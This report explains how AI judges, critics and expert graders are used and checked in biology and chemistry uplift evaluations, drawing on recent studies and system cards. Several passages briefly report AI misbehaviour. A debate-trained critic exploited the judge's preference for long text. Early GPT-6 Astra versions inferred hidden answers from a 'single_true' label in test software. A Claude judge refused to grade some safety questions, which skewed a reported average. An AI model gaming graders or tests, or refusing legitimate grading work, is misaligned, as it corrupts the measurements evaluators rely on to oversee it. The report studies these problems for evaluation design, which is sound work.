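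A weak judge may recognise an error once another model points it out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model solved the problem and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model read the exchange and decided whether the solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic.

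The researchers scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the problem for themselves.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain with critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
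| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings. The judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for right solutions hardly changed. This is the improvement an uplift evaluation needs most when its judge is too lenient.

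In the two pairings without a significant gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also began to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge and the judge checks its claims. With only five pairings, they can't separate these two conditions from each other or from the models' general capability.

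Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument changed few verdicts, so an evaluator could ask for one critique instead of running a full debate. On the programming problems, adding a second model that argued for its own solution helped less than the critic did, so the gain didn't come simply from using more computation.

Critics can also learn to exploit the judge. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a critic to win arguments about mathematics, and it soon began to write very long critiques because the judge favoured long text. An evaluator who uses an existing model as the critic avoids this kind of training, but may still want to limit critique length.

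### From code to laboratory procedures

An objection to a program can be easy to check. If the critic gives an input for which the program returns the wrong result, the judge can work through that one case instead of analysing the whole program. The researchers could also run tests to see which programs were correct. They can't run a written laboratory procedure in this way, and they shouldn't try to carry out a hazardous one.

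Some objections to a procedure are easy to check. If the objection is that step 9 uses a liquid discarded in step 4, the judge only has to read those two steps. But if the objection is to purifying table salt by cooling a hot solution, a judge without the relevant chemistry knowledge has to either accept the objection unchecked or ignore it. Search could help here, because the objection identifies the fact to look up.

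The critic may also share the writer's mistakes. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics approved wrong solutions more often than they invented objections to right ones. A critic that is the same model as the writer probably won't object to a false belief they share. A critic from another developer would help only partly, as with diverse panels.

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, that no program can test. The statements covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and a judge picked the one they thought was true before and after reading the debate. Human judges without expertise were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it.

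Among weaker models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. In this design, one debater always had to defend a false statement, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree. Letting the critic agree is probably better for checking procedures, because a critic that must object will also produce convincing objections to procedures that work.

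These results leave open whether a critic would help grade a laboratory procedure, and Elasky and colleagues say they have not shown that their findings extend beyond code and logic. Evaluators could find out by repeating the planted-error test on harmless procedures, with and without a critic. They would have to include sound procedures to see whether the critic also leads the judge to reject those.

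### Harmless stand-in tasks

If a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task has a known answer or a measurable result, evaluators may not need a judge. They could ask people to grow alum crystals with a model's help, then weigh the crystals. Polished writing can't change the weight, and a person who follows bad instructions gets a poor result. A written task could ask for a quantity that a program can compare with the correct value.

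It is hard to infer performance on the dangerous task from success on the stand-in. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) calls this the proxy task challenge and warns that performance on such tasks does not always predict what people can do in practice. The stand-in overstates a model's ability if the model was trained on hundreds of descriptions of a common school experiment but very few of the hazardous procedure. It can also understate that ability if it requires more manual skill than the dangerous task does.

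The paper recommends describing tasks along several dimensions and measuring how similar they are. For laboratory work, these could include the number of steps, the precision required and how much has been published about the method. Researchers would then test whether performance on one harmless task predicts performance on a similar one. If they published the similarity values, later studies could place new tasks on the same scale.

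If the models that help most with crystallising alum also help most with crystallising sugar, that supports using one crystallisation task to predict another, but it provides little evidence about a task that involves growing cells. Researchers can't ethically carry out the dangerous task, so they can only infer whether results from harmless tasks apply to it. Using harmless stand-ins therefore replaces uncertainty about the judge with uncertainty about whether the results apply to the dangerous task. The evidence is most convincing when several different stand-ins give the same result.

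### Judges that refuse

The most capable judge may be unavailable for hazardous tasks because its developer trained it to refuse requests about dangerous material, or because a separate filter blocks them. Either safeguard may be unable to tell an evaluator from someone who wants to misuse the answer.

A judge's refusals can distort results without anyone noticing. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian language model, used Claude to grade answers to six safety questions. Claude refused to score two of the questions, whatever the answer said. The safety average was therefore based on only four questions, which the original report didn't mention. The paper recommends recording how often the judge refuses each item.

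The distortion is worse if the judge grades some answers to a question but refuses to grade others. Detailed, competent answers may trigger more refusals than vague ones. Suppose a judge refuses to grade 30 of 100 answers and passes 14 of the other 70, for a pass rate of 20% excluding refusals. If 20 of the refused answers would have worked and the judge's other verdicts are right, the true rate is 34%. Counting refusals as failures would understate the true rate even more, at 14%.

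Evaluators therefore need the developer's permission to use a suitable version of the judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse, among the resources outside evaluators may need for high-stakes questions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that such access helps evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that won't. Both papers discuss access to the model under test, but the same reasoning applies to the judge.

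Developers decide who gets this access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, many independent organisations have only public access or a short period of access before launch, rarely more than a few weeks. An evaluator who wants the judge and the tested model to come from different developers may need agreements with both. Providers also sometimes change a model during an evaluation, so earlier and later grades may not be comparable.

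An evaluator without access to the strongest judge may have to use a weaker one that will grade the material. Expert references, small checks and a critic then matter more, but a critic may refuse hazardous text for the same reasons a judge might.

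## Checking judges against experts and laboratory results

Evaluators can find out how often a judge is wrong only by comparing its verdicts with something more reliable, usually an expert's opinion of the same text. They can also have someone carry out the procedure, but this takes much longer and is not an option when the procedure is dangerous. Experts make mistakes too, and a correctly written procedure can still fail in the laboratory.

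### Who counts as an expert

People with a PhD in the right subject can miss the error in a procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scientists' scores on tests that the company uses to assess its models' knowledge of biology. In one, the test-writers put errors that OpenAI calls egregious into published laboratory protocols, described the failed result and asked how to fix the procedure. Nineteen PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience took the test, and about four in five scored 54% or less.

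On another test, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, but the scoring makes them look worse than they were. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. Someone with a 78% chance of judging each statement correctly would get all of a set of six right about 23% of the time (0.78⁶), if their errors are independent. Grading a procedure with a good rubric is also easier for an expert than answering these questions, because the rubric lists what to look for.

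The best-qualified grader is probably someone who has carried out the procedure. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, and it says that only people who have tried the protocol themselves know the answers to some of them. There may be no one who has used every technique in a long procedure, so evaluators may need several experts to grade one answer.

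GPT-6 Astra, the model the card describes, scored 55.8% on the virologists' test, far above the virologists' average. If a judge this capable disagrees with an expert, the evaluator can't assume the judge is wrong. It would be safer to ask a second expert to check the disputed step or to look up the value.

### How far experts agree

Errors by experts limit how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose each expert gives the right verdict on a procedure with probability e, and their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

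agreement = e² + (1 − e)²

The table shows what an evaluator would see with experts of different accuracy.

| Each expert is right | Two experts agree | A perfect judge agrees with an expert | A judge that is right 85% of the time agrees with an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 78% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 71% |

With the least accurate experts, a perfect judge seems to be wrong about one procedure in five. Good judges also become harder to tell apart, as the perfect judge's lead over the other judge shrinks from 13.5 points in the top row to 9 in the bottom row.

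An evaluator needs to know how often experts agree with each other before interpreting how often they agree with a judge. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' study, the judge and the chemists had 88% agreement. That would be excellent if two chemists agreed on only 82% of the pairs, but less impressive if they agreed on 99%.

These calculations fail if the judge and the experts make the same mistakes. If both tend to favour the longer answer, for example, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce. Experts who learned from the same textbooks may also share false beliefs, which limits what an evaluator gains by asking several of them. OpenAI calculated a baseline of 80% from the experts' most common answer to each of its 60 questions on hands-on knowledge.

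Some disagreements between experts and judges are about the grading standard rather than the science. In the petunia task, the experts and the judge disagreed about whether a plan has to name its vector, and two experts could easily disagree about that too. Evaluators can reduce such disagreements by describing to graders the person who will follow the instructions, including how much that person knows.

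### Blind grading and what it costs

An expert who sees the judge's verdict first may adopt it. Suppose an expert working alone would disagree with a judge on 20 of 100 procedures, but adopts the judge's verdict on 8 of them after reading its reasons. Measured agreement rises from 80% to 88%, although the judge is no more accurate.

Evaluators can have the experts choose first, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did. They can then let the experts revise their verdicts after seeing the judge's assessment, and record both versions, because a judge sometimes points out an error that an expert overlooked. In an uplift study, the experts also shouldn't know which procedures came from people who had the AI model, since they may expect those procedures to be better.

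Expert verdicts are expensive. Kaunismaa and colleagues paid chemists about $20,500 to assess 120 pairs of answers, or roughly $171 a pair. The chemists also rated the judge's reasoning, so a verdict alone might cost less. At that price, the 200 expert grades per group assumed in the earlier examples of statistical correction would cost about $68,000 for two groups. A second opinion on every procedure would double that. The evaluator may also have to pay again for each new model.

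### A trial in the laboratory

Experts can judge whether a written procedure looks right, but not whether a beginner could carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested beginners' performance directly, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

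The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone on five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing virus particles of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

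Instruments measured the trial's results, so it needed no judge. For the pipetting task, participants diluted a food dye, and a machine checked whether all 15 samples were within 5% of the correct concentration. Couriers collected samples under code names and mixed those from the two groups, so the staff who tested them didn't know who had used AI.

Laboratory measurements can show whether a sample meets a standard, but people still have to decide what the standard should be. In this trial, so few participants passed the pipetting task that on the second day the researchers added an easier standard for moving on to the next tasks. They also lowered the pass mark for producing virus particles after the trial had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI.

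| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus particles) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew the cells successfully, among people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without, so the difference between the groups is very weak evidence about the effect of AI. The AI group did better at growing cells, although the difference among all participants could be due to chance. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner.

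Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a drop of about a quarter and a more than twofold increase. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

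For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the control group. This suggests a modest benefit that the final success rates were too low to reveal. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were far too high, although growing cells was easier than expected. An expert who reads a written procedure and estimates a beginner's chance of success makes a similar prediction. Experts may be good at finding errors in the chemistry but poor at estimating how often people will succeed.

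### Written and computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that beginners gained much more with AI than with only the internet. The study used eight sets of "in silico" (computer-based) biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 with a technical background and programming experience worked on longer computer tasks, usually one each.

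People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts on three of the four task sets with expert results. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask colleagues. The AI models alone often did better than the people using them.

Judge leniency can't explain most of the results, although a judge that gives polished answers too much credit could produce a difference like this. In five of the eight task sets, people answer multiple-choice questions, so a program can check their answers against a key. These five include the set with the largest improvement, where accuracy rose about fourfold. Of the other three, one asks for short written responses and two involve longer work with computer tools.

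The fourfold increase may exaggerate how much more people knew. The question set with the largest improvement asks people to pick all the true statements from a list. Suppose each question has six statements and people get credit only if they judge all six correctly. If AI raises their chance of judging each statement correctly from 65% to 82%, the share of questions they get right rises fourfold, from about 8% to 30%.

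### What the two studies show about judging text

Both studies used AI models from 2025 and compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Type of work | Laboratory | Written and computer tasks |
| Estimated effect of AI on success or accuracy | × 1.42 | × 4.16 |
| 95% interval | 0.74 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

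The contrast suggests that a large improvement on written tasks can accompany a small one in the laboratory. A better judge wouldn't close this gap, because most of Zhang and colleagues' tasks had answers that a program could check. But the studies differed in tasks, participants and scoring as well as setting, so the difference between the two ratios doesn't measure how much of the improvement is lost between text and laboratory.

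A simple model shows how the gap can arise. Let c be the share of people who end up with correct instructions and s the share of those who then carry them out successfully. If nobody succeeds with wrong instructions, the success rate is

p = c·s

If AI raises c from 30% to 60% while s stays at 10%, the success rate doubles from 3% to 6%. In a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', that would mean about five successes instead of two, a difference that is hard to tell from chance. If people can already find correct instructions online, AI hardly changes c or the success rate.

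A judge that grades written instructions measures c but can't measure s, which depends on skill, practice and help during the work. AI could also raise s, for example by looking at a photograph of unhealthy cells and suggesting what went wrong. The grade for a written plan wouldn't include that benefit, so text grades can underestimate uplift as well as overestimate it.

Hong and colleagues' records suggest that flawed instructions and poor execution both caused failures. On the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, errors that a judge with enough knowledge could have found in the text. The AI group submitted its first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but was about equally likely to request the right ones. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues think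 that people may learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading.

Neither study compared a judge's verdicts with laboratory results, so neither can show how well the verdicts predict those results. Researchers could make this comparison with harmless procedures, such as growing crystals. A judge and several experts would grade each procedure, and then skilled technicians and beginners would each try to carry it out. The technicians' results would show whether the procedure was correct, and the beginners' results would show whether it was sufficient for someone with little training. Some of the procedures would have to contain only one error, since those are the hardest to grade.

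Such a study would be expensive. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. Technicians could test a set of short procedures much faster, so evaluators could at least find out whether the judge recognises a correct text.

### Using existing laboratory data

Evaluators can also use measurements that others have already made. OpenAI's card describes four such tests of whether a model could help an expert design something new, three of which use unpublished data. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra had to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. A company had measured 411 altered versions, and the model was given about half of the results and asked to predict the rest.

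A program scores the predictions by how much of the variation in the measurements they explain, so no judge is needed. A perfect score would be 1. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, compared with 0.30 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the data are unpublished, the model can't have learned them in training. OpenAI still relied on experts for the threshold of 0.60, which it set after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside specialists.

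OpenAI is retiring an older test that relied on another model's predictions. The tested model designed DNA sequences meant to bind certain proteins. BPNet, a specialised neural network rather than a language model, predicted how well they would bind, but nobody made the sequences to check. OpenAI expects that, as models improve, it will become harder to tell whether they have learned more biology or only imitate BPNet's mistakes. Evaluators face the same problem when a judge model's approval is the only evidence that an answer is correct.

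A test based on laboratory data can still have other flaws. In a second test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to identify which proteins had bound to a target in experiments. The model was not supposed to know that each group of five contained exactly one such protein, but some early versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred this from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

These tests suit narrow questions with numerical answers. They can't replace a judge for a 20-step procedure, because nobody has measured what happens when people follow the particular steps a new model writes.

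### What developers should report about judges

Outsiders can't assess a judge unless the developer describes it, so in their reporting standard, STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe the judge model, any changes to it, its grading process and any comparison with other graders. For human graders, a report should say who the graders were, how they graded and how far they agreed with each other. For any kind of grader, it should explain where the grading criteria came from and how the developer checked the quality of those criteria.

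STREAM covers what developers report, not how good their evaluations are. A developer could answer every question about a judge by disclosing that it agreed with experts only 60% of the time. The last question in the standard's summary checklist is whether the report says if anyone made a comparison, so a developer could also satisfy it by saying that nobody did. Readers would then at least know that the judge's accuracy was uncertain.

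Some details could help people misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and then publish that body's statement. A detail missing from a public report therefore doesn't mean that the developer failed to do the work.

### What recent system cards report

The table compares some of STREAM's questions with what OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports about its two biological tests with open-ended answers. ProtocolQA Open-Ended is the test with errors in published protocols, and TroubleshootingBench uses protocols that are not available online.

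| Question | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|
| How many questions? | 108 | 156 |
| Where did they come from? | OpenAI adapted a multiple-choice test | PhD scientists wrote them, and other experts reviewed them |
| Who or what graded the answers? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Did anyone compare the grader with people or another model? | Not stated | Not stated |
| How well did experts do? | 80th percentile of 54%, from 19 scientists | 80th percentile of 36.4%, from 12 scientists |
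| How well did GPT-6 Astra do? | 41.4% | 48.4% |

The card's section on biological and chemical tests doesn't say whether a person or a model graded these answers. Grading errors could matter most for ProtocolQA Open-Ended, because GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold on that test but 12 points above the threshold on TroubleshootingBench. A grader would have to misgrade a substantial share of answers to change either result, and readers have no figures for the grader's error rate.

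OpenAI gives more detail about graders elsewhere in the card. In a cybersecurity test, it found that the public grading program couldn't always determine whether a model had exploited the intended flaw. It added a second AI agent to investigate the cause and reported the improvement to the test's maintainers. For its tests of whether one model can monitor another, it names the monitoring model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and uses a score that combines both kinds of error. It reports that in one of these tests, most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements with the grader about what should count.

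The way refusals are counted can affect a result more than a few grading errors. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on the 60 questions about hands-on knowledge. According to the card, OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper limit on what the model can do, which raises the score from below the 80% threshold to 90%. The two scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Leaving out the refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

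SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, uses this last method in its part of the card. The method can inflate the score of a model that mainly refuses questions it would have got wrong. In a report on another unreleased model, SecureBio notes that on two of its tests, the only models with higher corrected scores than that model had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. SecureBio grades open answers with rubrics, according to the same report.

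OpenAI's card also reports that an answer by GPT-6 Astra was the first from any model to get full credit on both criteria of one of SecureBio's planning tests. SecureBio's experts then raised doubts about the plan's efficiency and reliability, so it remained uncertain whether it would work in practice. A developer that published only the grade would have left out these doubts, which were the most useful information about the answer.

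Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses two levels of chemical and biological capability, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because Claude Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for an earlier model. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

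Anthropic later released a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from its system card. Teams worked with the model on two scientific scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, and graders assessed their reports. No report produced with this or earlier models had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

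The plans still seem poor based on their feasibility scores, but the time estimates suggest that the model helped a great deal. Readers can't judge the risk without knowing which measure counts and what value would be too high. STREAM calls for developers to state such values, and thezvi complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have triggered the higher level.

The time estimates are also less reliable than a comparison with a control group. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that people's impressions of how much AI helps can be misleading. During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI came to think it was less useful.
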